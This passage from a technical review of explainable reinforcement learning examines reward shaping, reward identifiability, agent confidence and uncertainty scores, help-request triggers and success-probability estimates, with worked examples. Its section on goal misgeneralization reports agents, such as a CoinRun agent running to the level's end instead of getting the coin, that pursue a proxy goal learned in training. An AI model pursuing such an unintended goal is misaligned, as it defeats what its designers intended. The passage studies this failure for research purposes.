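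Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a method that avoids such loops. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for every move from s to s′:

added reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns extra reward, and moving back loses it, so the agent gains nothing by going in a circle. Ng and colleagues proved that the added reward does not change which policies are optimal.

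The proof is short. A fully trained Q-value equals the average of the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s,a) = average of [r + γ max Q(s′,b)]

Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = average of [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′,b) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the brackets are the new reward. Q − Φ therefore satisfies the same equation for the new reward as Q did for the old one, so it must be the new Q-value. Within a state s, every action's Q-value falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. The state's value also falls by Φ(s), but this amount varies from state to state, which can change which states have the highest value.

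Suppose the designer of the corridor gives rooms 1, 2 and 3 potentials of 0, 3 and 6, and the dock, where the episode ends, a potential of 0. The robot now earns 2.7 for going from room 1 to room 2, 2.4 for going on to room 3, and 4 for the last step onto the dock. The fully trained table becomes:

| Room | Potential | Q(left) | Q(right) | New V | Old V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 8.10 | 8.10 |
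| 2 | 3 | 4.29 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.10 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 |

The robot still goes right in every room and ends at the dock. But room 1 now has the highest value, because the robot collects part of its reward on the way and has less left to collect as it nears the dock. An explanation layer would report room 1 as the learned goal, although room 1 was a situation to avoid under the original rewards and the robot leaves it at the first opportunity.

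In the extreme case, the designer sets each room's potential equal to its old value. Every move to the right then gets a reward of 0, and every move to the left gets a negative reward. All the state values are 0, so by the definition every room is both a maximum and a minimum.

The second robot's different reward does not change what it tries to reach, so it does not justify a different report. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives the added reward. The other receives only the original reward, but its Q-values start higher by Φ(s). If both go through the same experiences, their Q-values change by the same amounts at every step, and they choose each action with the same probability throughout training. Their Q-tables always differ by Φ(s), so the tables' maxima can differ too. The result covers the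 action-selection rule that the Frogger agents used.

A designer who has added such a reward can correct the report by adding Φ(s) back to the state values before looking for maxima. The designer can also read preferences from the gaps in value between actions in the same state, which show which way the agent will go but don't identify its destination. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that potentials leave these gaps unchanged. In room 3, the value of going right is 1.9 higher than that of going left in both versions of the corridor.

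### What behaviour and Q-values reveal about the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning ignores the values and tries to infer a reward function from the agent's behaviour, but many rewards fit the same behaviour. If the reward is the same everywhere, for example, every action is optimal, so that reward fits anything an agent might do. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Russell pointed out the problem in 1998, and two years later Ng and Russell characterized a class of rewards that fit a given policy.

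Cao and colleagues measure how much remains open for an agent that earns a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. They prove that for any policy of this kind, and any state values v that someone cares to choose, there is exactly one reward that produces both:

reward(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × average v(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Because v can be anything, an observer can pick any state as the supposed goal, give it the highest value and find a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly.

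This is because the corridor has six unknown rewards, one for each of the two actions in each of the three rooms, while the policy gives only three independent numbers. These are the chances of going right in each room, which also determine the chances of going left. Three numbers therefore remain free, and they correspond to the three state values.

An explanation layer can infer more than such an observer because it can also read the Q-values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that accurate Q-values determine the average immediate reward of every action. To calculate it, the explanation layer subtracts the discounted value of the next state from the action's Q-value. In the original corridor, going right in room 2 gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and going right in room 3 gives 10 − 0 = 10.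 The reward therefore comes from the step onto the dock, which the maxima alone did not show. An explanation layer that stores average rewards can look this up directly, so it makes sense to show them alongside the maxima.

Q-values still don't show how much each outcome contributes to an average. Suppose the robot slips on one in ten attempts to go right from room 2. One reward gives it 1 for arriving in room 3 and 0 for slipping, and another gives it 0 for arriving and 9 for slipping. Both average 0.9, so the Q-values are the same. If someone dries the floor and the robot stops slipping, it earns 1 per move under the first reward and nothing under the second.

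Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards can depend on the next state, Q-values from one environment don't constrain the average rewards in a new environment wherever actions have different effects. The SRI tables have the same limitation because they average rewards by action. Keeping a separate average for each next state would fix this for outcomes the agent has already encountered.

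### When two goals coincide throughout training

Even someone who knows the reward exactly may not know what the agent will pursue outside training. The classic demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent was rewarded only for collecting it. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

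This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct, unlike the fear-water agent's, but "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, and the second was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. In a maze game, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. After training with many chests and few keys, they kept collecting keys even when there were twice as many keys as chests.

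The CoinRun agent also had a value estimate that an explanation layer could have read. Langosco and colleagues compared its values on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An explanation layer would probably have reported the end of the level as the learned goal. But the contradiction check would have found nothing wrong in the training history, because the agent was next to a coin every time it stood at the end of a level.

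In a further test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable and found that the agent's actions did not match its value estimates. The agent used an actor-critic method, in which one part, the critic, estimates values and another, the actor, chooses actions. Although the reward was for the coin, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An agent acting on those values would have stopped there, but the actor kept moving right, through the wall, all 114 times it reached it.

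In an actor-critic agent, the critic estimates state values and the actor chooses actions, so the two may not match. A report based on state values describes the critic, and a user needs to check separately that the actor behaves accordingly. Q-learning agents, such as those in Frogger, can't have quite this mismatch, because the same Q-values determine both their state values and their choices.

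### What varied environments can settle

More varied training can prevent some of these failures. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, agents kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until it could appear across quite a large area.

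An agent can also keep learning after training. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes one that did so in the test levels without any information about rewards, and reports that it generalized to seeking the coin.

Varied tests are instead used to find out what an existing agent pursues. Each new environment rules out some of the goals that fitted the earlier behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) formalises this idea. Observing an optimal policy in an environment limits what the reward can be, and only rewards that satisfy the limits from every environment remain possible.

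Cao and colleagues show that if two agents have the same reward, and their discount factors or the effects of their actions differ sufficiently, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. This works because comparing the policies separates immediate rewards from later ones. For instance, changing the discount factor changes how much later rewards count but doesn't affect immediate ones.

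This is a good answer to the claim that behaviour can never reveal a goal, but it relies on conditions that tests of a trained agent may not meet. The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally for its reward in both environments, allowing for the bonus for variety. The CoinRun agent learned in one kind of level and kept the same habits in another, where they may not have been optimal for any simple reward. In the game with chests, the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory. Cao and colleagues also point out that if the two environments are too similar in their effects, small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the inferred reward.

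Testers also have to think of the alternative goals they want to distinguish. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent was not pursuing it, but not whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply to the right. Testers needed the permeable wall to distinguish those two goals.

The designer of an explanation layer could use the same tests by recording a history in levels where the coin has moved, then repeating the search for maxima and contradictory goals. For the CoinRun agent, the high values at the end of a level with no coin nearby would then count as a contradictory goal, which the original training levels could not have revealed.

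## Can the agent report how sure it is of a decision?

An explanation layer can measure how much an agent's choices vary in a situation, and its designers often treat consistent choices as a sign of confidence. But varied choices may only mean that several actions are equally good, and an agent can make the same bad choice every time. In Frogger, the optimized agent's choices were mostly consistent on the river, where it lost 69% of its lives.

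### Evenness and confidence

Evenness is entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

evenness = −Σ p ln p / ln N

Here p is the probability of each action and N is the number of actions. An agent that always takes the same action has an evenness of 0, and one that takes all actions equally often has an evenness of 1. Suppose a frog moves north 70% of the time and in each of the other three directions 10% of the time. North contributes 0.25 to the sum and each other direction 0.23, for a total of 0.94. Dividing by ln 4 (1.39) gives an evenness of 0.68.

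Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a confidence score that runs from −1 to 1:

confidence = 1 − 2 × evenness

The frog's confidence is about −0.36, although it clearly favours one action. If it instead split its choices 50–50 between two equally good actions, its evenness would be 0.5 and its confidence 0. Confidence is higher in the second case, where the frog has no favourite, because entropy mainly reflects how many actions the frog still chooses among rather than how much it prefers the top one.

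The score also depends on how many actions the agent can choose from. A 50–50 split between two actions gives a confidence of −1 if they are the only actions, 0 if there are four in all, and 0.70 if there are a hundred. Comparing the confidence of agents with different numbers of actions is therefore risky.

### Where the probabilities come from

For Frogger, Sequeira and Gervasio used the share of visits on which the agent took each action, in training and testing combined. They note that the explanation layer could also use the agent's current policy or its scaled Q-values. In room 2 of the corridor, where the Q-values are 7.29 for left and 9 for right, these sources give very different results:

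| Source of the probabilities | Left | Right | Evenness | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action counts, training | 30% | 70% | 0.88 | −0.76 |
| Action counts, training and testing | 15% | 85% | 0.61 | −0.22 |
| Action counts, testing | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Policy at temperature 20 | 48% | 52% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Policy at temperature 1 | 15% | 85% | 0.62 | −0.24 |
| Policy at temperature 0.05 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
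| Q-values as shares of their total | 45% | 55% | 0.99 | −0.98 |

The policy rows use softmax, a rule that makes each action's probability proportional to e^(Q/temperature). The Q-values are the same in all three rows, so the change in confidence comes entirely from the temperature, which the designer chose. In Frogger, the temperature started at about 20 and fell to about 1 after 600 training games, then to 0.05.

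The effect of a given temperature depends on the size of the rewards. At a temperature of 20, the corridor robot chooses almost at random because its two Q-values differ by only 1.71. At the same temperature, a frog choosing between two actions whose Q-values differ by 100 would take the worse one less than 1% of the time.

Treating each Q-value as a share of the total makes the robot look undecided even when it always goes right. Adding the progress rewards from the previous section lowers the evenness of these shares in room 3 from 0.99 to 0.93 without changing what the robot does.

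### The Frogger counts

Sequeira and Gervasio counted a situation as certain if its evenness was at most 0.1 and as uncertain if it was at least 0.85. Most situations were neither:

| | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain situations | 33 | 10 | 2 |
| Uncertain situations | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Neither | 307 | 367 | 178 |

These counts rank the three agents in the same order as their performance, which the mean prediction error does not. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute the fear-water agent's many uncertain situations to a less certain policy.

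The cut-offs have some odd effects. An agent counts as certain only if it takes the same action about 97% of the time or more. A frog that goes north 55% of the time and in each other direction 15% of the time counts as uncertain, but one that chooses equally among three directions does not, because its evenness is only 0.79.

Pooling training and test games also affects which situations count as uncertain. Because the agents' choices hardly varied in testing, a situation that an agent met equally often in both would have an evenness of only 0.77, even if the agent had chosen at random in training. The uncertain situations are therefore probably ones the agents met mostly in training. The fear-water agent, for example, was very uncertain on the logs, which it later avoided, so at least some of its 14 uncertain situations date from early in its learning.

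The optimized agent was least certain on the road, when cars trapped it near the edge of the screen. Its choices on the river were consistent but not always safe, because jumping can be the best action every time and still sometimes end in the water.

### Four reasons why choices vary

An agent may have low confidence because it is indifferent between several good options. The simulated hopping robot in Sequeira and Gervasio's later study performed very well, but its average confidence was −0.8. Its confidence about how to move its foot joint rose as it prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when moving the joint has little effect. An operator who stepped in whenever confidence was low would interrupt the robot when its choices mattered little.

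The robot's estimates for its actions can also be similar because it has hardly tried any of them. The estimates may then all be close to the starting value, which gives the robot no reason to prefer one action.

Another cause is deliberate exploration, from either a high softmax temperature or a bonus for varied actions. The hopping robot was trained with soft actor-critic, which includes such a bonus, and this may explain part of the robot's low score.

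Finally, a random environment can make an agent keep changing its decision. Suppose two docks each give a reward of 20 half the time and 0 otherwise. The robot's estimate for each dock rises and falls with the rewards it has recently received there, so a robot that always picks the dock with the higher estimate will keep switching between them.

Other records can help distinguish these causes. Similar Q-values and many visits suggest indifference, while few visits suggest ignorance. If the variation disappears at a low temperature, exploration probably caused it. If the same action in the same state leads to very different results, the environment is random, at least as far as the agent can observe.

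### Chance and lack of knowledge

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about outcomes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, such as whether an unreliable dock will work this time, and more experience doesn't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For example, a robot that has only gone right in a room doesn't know what happens if it goes left, and trying that action reduces the uncertainty.

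For agents that use neural networks, Sequeira and Gervasio define three scores that try to capture the stakes of a decision and these two kinds of uncertainty:

| Score | What it should capture | Formula | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiness | How much a wrong action could cost | Best Q-value − worst Q-value; or 2 × (highest − second-highest action probability) − 1 | Q-values, or the policy's probabilities |
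| Stochasticity | Aleatoric uncertainty | Average over actions of 1 − 4 × (distance of D from 0.5), where D measures the spread of returns | A distribution of possible returns for each action |
| Familiarity | Epistemic uncertainty | 1 − (2/K²) × sum of the distances between K models' predictions | Several models that predict the next state |

The two formulas for riskiness can give opposite results. Suppose a frog can move safely to either side, but moving forward or back would kill it. The best and worst Q-values are far apart, so the first formula gives a high risk. The second formula depends only on the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely actions, so a policy that chooses each safe move half the time gets −1, the lowest possible score. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same gap as a measure of confidence, which seems a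 better description of it.

For stochasticity, D is 0 when all the probability is on one return and 1 when it is split equally between the lowest and highest possible returns. The printed formula gives −1 in both cases and is highest for a moderate spread. For example, if possible returns run from 0 to 20, a dock that always returns 10 and a dock that returns 0 or 20 with equal chance both score −1, although only the first is predictable.

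Familiarity uses an ensemble of models, each trained on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The less data the models had about a situation, the more their predictions should differ. Suppose five models predict what happens when the corridor robot goes left from room 3 for the first time. Four predict room 2 and one predicts the dock, and the distance between the two predictions is 1. Eight pairs disagree, counting each pair in both orders, so familiarity is 1 − 2/25 × 8 = 0.36. If all five models agreed, it would be 1.

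Of the three agents that Sequeira and Gervasio studied, only the hopping robot had the models needed to compute familiarity, and its average familiarity was close to 1. The Breakout agent learned distributions of returns, so it had a stochasticity score. The StarCraft agent did not provide the data for either score.

### Separating the two kinds

A distributional agent learns a range of possible returns for each action instead of just an average. Many such agents store the range as quantiles. Each quantile is a return that the outcome falls below a given share of the time. For an unreliable dock, the lower quantiles should be 0 and the upper ones 20.

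One network's range can be wide because outcomes really vary or because its estimates are poor. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses an ensemble of distributional agents to separate the two, following a method by Clements and colleagues:

aleatoric = variance across quantiles of the networks' average estimate

epistemic = average across quantiles of the variance between networks

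The two add up to the total variance of all the estimates. With two networks that each store a low and a high quantile, the calculation looks like this:

| Action | Network A | Network B | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable dock, visited often | 0 and 20 | 0 and 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Steady dock, hardly visited | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 | 0 | 36 |
| Unreliable dock, visited a few times | 0 and 20 | 8 and 12 | 36 | 16 |

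*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) notes that the variance of an ensemble's predictions, which many systems use to measure uncertainty, mixes chance with lack of knowledge. To separate the two, its method measures how far apart the networks' predicted distributions are.

The split also assumes that the networks in an ensemble disagree by the right amount when they lack data. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) compared ensembles with a design that builds in assumptions about what the network should predict before it has seen any data. On a synthetic prediction task, that design's uncertainty estimates were better calibrated.

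### Why a network can be confident in an unfamiliar situation

A table of visit counts has a zero for any state the agent has never visited, but a neural network has no such record. It computes action probabilities for any input from the features it learned in training. If those features leave out whatever is new in a state, the probabilities will indicate just as much confidence as before.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied an agent that had learned to run to the right in the game CoinRun instead of getting the coin. They let the agent ask for help in 1,000 levels with the coin in a random place. When it asked, a second agent, trained on such levels, chose the action. They tried five triggers for asking, all based on the agent's action probabilities, including the entropy of those probabilities and the probability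 of the most likely action.

All five did better than never asking for help, but the agent rarely asked when it met the misplaced coin. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments, at the same overall rate, worked significantly better, probably because more of the help came early in the level. A detector for unusual observations did about as well as random asking when it used the agent's internal features, but its requests didn't coincide with the coin either.

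To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems on the test levels to decide when to ask. One received the game image and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features and asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. This suggests that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all, so no measure based on them could detect that it had moved. An ensemble might fail in the same way if all its members trained on levels with the coin at the end.

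### How to test calibration

A reported probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. For example, an agent should succeed in about 80% of the attempts it rates as 80% likely to succeed. Testers can't check the confidence score this way because it isn't the probability of any event, but they can check whether low scores go with poor results. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this for a robot's uncertainty. It ranks tasks by average uncertainty and by success rate, then correlates the two rankings. A correlation of −1 means that tasks with higher uncertainty always have lower success rates.

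For Q-values, testers can group decisions with similar predictions and compare each group's average prediction with the average of the reward plus the estimated value of the next step. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used such groups to correct a network's Q-values for a hopping robot, but 77–79% of the calibration error remained. Like a prediction error, this test compares one estimate with another, not with the final outcome.

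If a system reports a range or an upper limit, testers can count how often the true figure falls within it. In *SentryVLA* (2026), limits that should have held for 95% of a robot arm's candidate actions held for 94.4%. After a correction based on separate test data, they held for 95.0%.

Good averages can still hide errors at the decisions where uncertainty matters most. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested this with 33 distributional agents trained on simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. Prasad looked for situations in which the agent's estimates implied a trade-off between its two best actions, with one of them safer and the other offering more if things went well. The size of this trade-off is:

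excess gap = average gap between matching quantiles − gap between the two averages

If one action returns 10 for certain and another returns 0 or 20 with equal chance, their quantiles differ by 10 and their averages by 0, so the excess gap is 10. If the actions return 10 and 12 for certain, both gaps are 2, so the excess gap is 0, and the action that returns 12 is better however cautious the agent is.

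Prasad then restarted the game from saved copies of each situation, forced each action in turn and played on 2,000 times. These trials refuted between 40% and 95% of the largest implied trade-offs, depending on the game and the algorithm, and confirmed none in the 1,617 situations tested. In some Breakout situations the ball was already lost and all 2,000 continuations gave the same return, yet the agent's estimates still implied a choice between safety and risk.

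These games may contain few real trade-offs of this kind, so the lack of confirmations doesn't show that the agents would miss one. Prasad tested whether they would with a ten-step corridor in which the agent could take a safe reward or a gamble with the same average, and could see how large each gamble was. The same test confirmed trade-offs in 143 of 147 situations, and the other four had no gamble. Distributional estimates can therefore capture risk when it is clearly visible, but they can also contain risks that don't exist.

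Two common remedies, averaging five networks and recalibration, did not solve the problem. Averaging reduced the share of refuted trade-offs from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. Recalibration reduced the share only by shrinking the largest trade-offs so much that no sizeable ones remained.

The estimates were sometimes useful anyway. In the Breakout situations with the largest implied trade-offs, estimates from one type of agent identified the safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing the action with the higher average. In Seaquest, the same method was right 34% of the time, compared with 63% for the higher average. Prasad found nothing in the agents' own numbers that a user could use to tell which case applied.

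### When to ask a person for help

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify an interruption. The person also has to be able to improve the result by more than the interruption costs:

gain from asking = expected return with help − expected return without help − cost of asking

In room 2 of the corridor, going left instead of right lowers the robot's expected return by 1.71. If it has a 10% chance of making this mistake, perfect advice would raise its expected return by about 0.17, so an interruption with a penalty of 0.5 isn't worthwhile. The calculation needs reliable value estimates, which an agent may not have in an unfamiliar situation.

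Whether the agent should ask a person for advice also depends on why it is uncertain. Advice doesn't help if the options are equally good. If the outcome depends on chance, the person can't predict it either, but may know which risks are acceptable. Asking is most useful when the decision is important and the person knows something the agent doesn't.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to estimate how much human help would benefit it, using records of how helpful past interventions had been and how well it progressed alone. In simulations and a study with a physical robot, this method reduced unnecessary alerts and helped novice operators without making experts perform worse.

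Another approach, conformal prediction, sets the threshold for asking from past cases in which the right action is known. The designer picks a cut-off that the right action's score exceeded in, say, 95% of those cases. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action above the cut-off. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), it then goes ahead if one action is left and asks if several are. With a cut-off of 15%, the frog that goes north 70% of the time would proceed, and the frog split between two actions would ask. This reverses the frogs' order on the confidence score, although asking would still be pointless if the second frog's two actions were equally good.

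The 95% figure holds only if new situations resemble the past cases, which is less likely when a robot's earlier actions affect what it meets next. Poor scores also make the robot ask too often because they leave too many actions above the cut-off, as *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) points out. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses the effect of earlier actions by testing each threshold on complete runs and judging it by whether the robot finishes the task.

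Asking for advice can also help during training. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) let a simulated car consult an expert driving program at junctions without traffic lights. An ensemble of distributional estimates measured uncertainty from lack of knowledge across all the car's actions. It measured uncertainty from chance only among the worse outcomes of the action the car was about to take. The car asked for advice when either measure was high compared with its own recent values, and its success rate was 5–7% higher than that of the same algorithm without advice. This relative threshold suits training, when the typical level of uncertainty keeps changing. But a car that lacks knowledge equally in every situation may not ask much more often than a competent one, so a finished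 agent also needs a threshold tied to actual failures.

No method for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert is reliably best. Danesh and colleagues compared 23 such methods in 19 environments, using scores that subtracted a penalty for help, and none came first in more than three environments. Methods based on action probabilities significantly outperformed a detector for unusual observations in 10 of the 19, but requesting help at random, at a rate chosen in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Before relying on an agent's uncertainty to trigger requests for help, a designer should therefore check that it works better than asking equally often at random.

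## Can the agent say how likely an action is to succeed?

An agent can learn to estimate how likely an action is to lead to completing its task. Cruz and colleagues proposed three methods: counting past successes, learning a second table of success estimates, and converting Q-values with a formula. The formula needs no extra data, but it doesn't measure the probability of success, so it can give the same percentage to a long route that never fails and a gamble that usually fails.

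### Counting past successes

The memory-based method keeps a list of the actions the agent takes during a run. One table counts every use of each action in each state. If the run reaches the goal, a second table adds one for every item on the list. The probability of success is the second count divided by the first. If the corridor robot has gone right from room 2 40 times, and 30 of those were in runs that reached the dock, the probability is 75%.

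This count includes actions from the agent's whole training history, so it can differ from the success rate of its present policy. Suppose the first 50 uses of an action came in failed runs and the next 150 in successful ones. The count is again 75%, although the agent now succeeds every time. The method also counts uses instead of runs. If a robot takes the same action nine times while wandering in a failed run and once in a successful run, the count gives 10%, even though one of the two runs succeeded.

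Cruz and colleagues say the method can't be used for large tasks because the memory it needs grows with the number of states, actions and runs, and with the length of the runs. Their printed algorithm needs less memory, because it empties the list at the start of each run and keeps only the two tables of counts. A bigger obstacle is that agents working from camera images rarely see the same state twice, so most counts would stay at 0 or 1.

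### Learning a second table

The learning-based method trains a table of success estimates, P(s,a), alongside the Q-table:

new P(s,a) = P(s,a) + α × [success + P(s′,a′) − P(s,a)]

Here "success" is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise, a′ is the action it takes next, and α is the learning rate, which was 0.3 in the experiments. Suppose the estimate for going right in room 2 is 0.6, and the estimate for the robot's next action is 0.8. The first estimate rises by 0.3 × (0 + 0.8 − 0.6), to 0.66.

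The update has no discount factor, so a long route doesn't lower the estimate. It also ignores the rewards, so the designer can add rewards for progress without changing what the estimate means. Recent results count for more than old ones. For an action that completes the task directly, ten successes in a row raise the estimate from 0 to 97%, but a single failure then lowers it to 68%. The method stores its estimates in a table the same size as the Q-table, which doubles the storage.

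### Converting Q-values

The third method, the "introspection-based" one, needs no additional storage. It starts from a task with a single reward R at the end. If the agent is n discounted steps from that reward, then Q is roughly R × γⁿ, which gives:

n = log_γ(Q/R)

In room 1 of the corridor, the Q-value for going right is 8.1 and the reward is 10, so n is 2. Cruz and colleagues then turn this distance into a percentage:

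probability of success = (1 − σ) × (n / (2 log_γ 10) + 1) = (1 − σ) × (½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1)

The two versions are equal because dividing one base-γ logarithm by another gives a logarithm in base 10. The designer supplies σ, the share of moves that go wrong at random. The method sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

Only σ in the derivation concerns the chance of failure, since n is a number of steps. Cruz and colleagues chose the ½ and the 1 to make the curve resemble the results of the other two methods. For the corridor robot in room 1, the formula gives 95% for going right and 93% for going left. But the trained robot reaches the dock either way, and going left only adds one move.

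The figures below are calculations from the formula, not experimental results. They assume that σ is 0 and that failure earns no reward.

| Situation | True chance | Q/R | Formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain success after 20 discounted steps, γ = 0.9 | 100% | 0.12 | 54% |
| Certain success after 20 discounted steps, γ = 0.99 | 100% | 0.82 | 96% |
| Certain success after 44 discounted steps, γ = 0.9 | 100% | 0.01 | 0% |
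| Immediate gamble | 50% | 0.50 | 85% |
| Immediate gamble | 12% | 0.12 | 54% |

The first and last rows get the same percentage because discounting and risk both lower the Q-value, and the formula cannot separate them. The first two rows differ only in the discount factor. Each step lowers the reported chance by 2.3 percentage points when the factor is 0.9, but by only 0.2 when it is 0.99, so a designer can raise the reported chance by over 40 points without making the robot more reliable.

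The formula does preserve the agent's ranking, because a higher Q-value never gets a lower percentage. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on scoring language models' partial answers, notes that conversions of this kind keep the order but change the calibration. The formula therefore reliably shows a user which action the agent prefers, but not how likely that action is to work.

Q-values of zero or less have no logarithm. If failure earns −1 and success earns 1, an immediate action with a 50% chance of success has a Q-value of 0, and a riskier one has a negative Q-value. Treating all of these as 0% would hide large differences. Cruz's *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* lists four actions from the 2019 grid world, all with negative Q-values. Counting successes gave 73.6% and 65.6% for two of them and 0% for the other two.

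### The six-room test

Cruz and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated robot that starts in room 0 and has to reach a table in room 5. Two routes lead there, each through two other rooms. The robot can go through the door on its left or right, or stay where it is. Each of the four rooms along the way has an exit that ends the run in failure. Reaching the table earns 1 and taking an exit earns −1. In one version every move works as intended, and in the other, 10% do not. Twenty agents trained for 300 runs in each version.

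After 50 runs of the version without random moves, the chance of success from the starting room, as estimated from the memory count, was 70% for going right, 48% for going left and 64% for staying put. The left and right routes are equally good, so the 22-point gap between them reflects which one the agents had explored more. By the end of training, the three figures were almost the same.

The comparison used the mean squared error between each method's estimates and the memory count. As a control, Cruz and colleagues added 20% random noise to the count itself:

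| | No random moves | 10% random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 0.0110–0.0178 | 0.0153–0.0171 |
| Formula | 0.0065–0.0095 | 0.0045–0.0068 |
| Memory count plus noise | 0.0187–0.0245 | 0.0166–0.0271 |

The square roots give a typical difference from the count of 7 to 10 percentage points for the formula and 10 to 13 for the learned table. For going right with random moves, the learned table was slightly further from the count than the noisy copy was.

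These errors measure agreement with the count, which lags behind the agent's current success rate as the agent improves. A learned table that correctly followed the current policy would therefore disagree with the count. The formula also had an advantage, because Cruz and colleagues had shaped it to match the other methods. To test accuracy, one could pause training at several points, run the agent many times from each room and record how often it succeeded.

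One example allows a rough check. In room 1, going left leads to the exit. With 10% of moves random, a robot that chooses left leaves at least 90% of the time, so its chance of success can't exceed 10%. The count gave 4.8%, which is within that limit, but the learned table gave 14.6% and the formula 22.7%. For going right, towards the table, the three methods gave 86.9%, 93.8% and 85.9% respectively.

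The 22.7% also depends on the order of the calculation. The average Q-value for going left was 0.12, which the formula converts to 49%. Cruz and colleagues probably converted each agent's Q-value first, counting negative values as 0%, and then averaged the percentages.

### Sorting objects, and a demonstration with a real robot

In the second task, a simulated robot arm sorts six objects onto two tables, working from camera images. Each of the first five objects earns 0.4 and the sixth earns 1, for a total of 3. Misplacing an object earns −1 and ends the run. Cruz and colleagues used only the formula for this task. Averaged over ten agents, it gave a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object first and 38% for moving left.

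They did not compare these figures with how often the arm sorted all six objects, and the rewards along the way make the figures hard to interpret. If a flawless arm places an object every third move, its first action has a Q-value of about 1.12 with the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, and the formula gives 79%. An arm that places five objects correctly and always misplaces the sixth has a Q-value of about 0.78, and the formula gives 71%, although it never completes the task.

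The network's design is another reason to doubt the estimated chances of success. According to the paper, its last layer was a softmax, so the four outputs were positive and added up to 1. If those outputs served as the Q-values, they were shares of a total rather than estimates of reward. An untrained network that gave each action a share of 0.25 would result in a 46% chance of success for each. Even an action with the entire share would get only 76%.

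The real-world demonstration recreated the six rooms, and the robot explained its actions to a user with either a Q-value or a percentage. For the robot's first move, the Q-value was 0.744 and the percentage was 95.8%, but the formula gives 93.6% for that Q-value. A result of 95.8% would require a Q-value of about 0.82, but the first move can be worth at most 0.81 because the reward of 1 is discounted over two steps. Cruz and colleagues present the demonstration as a proof of concept and call for larger studies.

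### Tasks that don't end

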